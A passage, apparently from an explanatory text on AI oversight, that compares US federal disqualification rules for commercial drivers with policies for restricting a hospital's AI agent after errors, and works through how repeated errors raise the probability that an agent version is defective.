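Professional drivers have faced both temporary and permanent bans for decades. In the United States, federal rule 49 CFR 383.51 sets out when truck and bus drivers lose the right to drive those vehicles. The table gives a simplified selection of its provisions.

| Conviction | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| Serious traffic violation, such as driving at least 15 miles an hour over the limit | No ban | 60 days, if within three years |
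| Major offence, such as drunk driving or causing a death through negligence in a commercial vehicle | One year, or three if carrying hazardous materials | Life, but a state may lift the ban after ten years |
| Using a commercial vehicle to commit a felony involving drug dealing or severe human trafficking | Life, with no way back | Not applicable |

To return after ten years, a driver must complete a state-approved rehabilitation programme. A driver who commits another major offence after returning is barred for life.

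The bans that nobody can lift are mostly for people who used a truck to commit a serious crime. A driver whose negligence kills someone is banned for a year after a first conviction. So the law doesn't make a ban permanent just because the harm was irreversible, as Policy A would. The law also requires a conviction first, whereas Policy A would permanently restrict the agent before anyone had checked the label on the volume.

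The comparison with drivers is weaker than it looks. Losing a licence can cost a driver their living, and fairness is one reason to give people a second chance. The hospital owes its agent no such chance, so it can justifiably be stricter. A fault in a model version is also present in every copy, unlike one driver's bad habits. But a ten-year wait, which is sensible for someone who needs to stop drinking, serves no purpose for a model. If developers release a version every six months, 20 new ones will have come out by then, and the old weights will be no better than on the day of the error.

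The much harsher response to a repeat offence carries over best. In the earlier example of sound and defective agents, an agent that made one error after 1,000 clean tasks had only about a one in 4,000 chance of being defective. A second error on the next task raises that chance to about 2.4%, and a third in a row raises it to 72%. For an agent that fails its first two tasks, the chance is already 99.8%. A rule that counted only errors would treat these two agents the same after their second error, although the one that failed from the start is about 40 times as likely to be defective.
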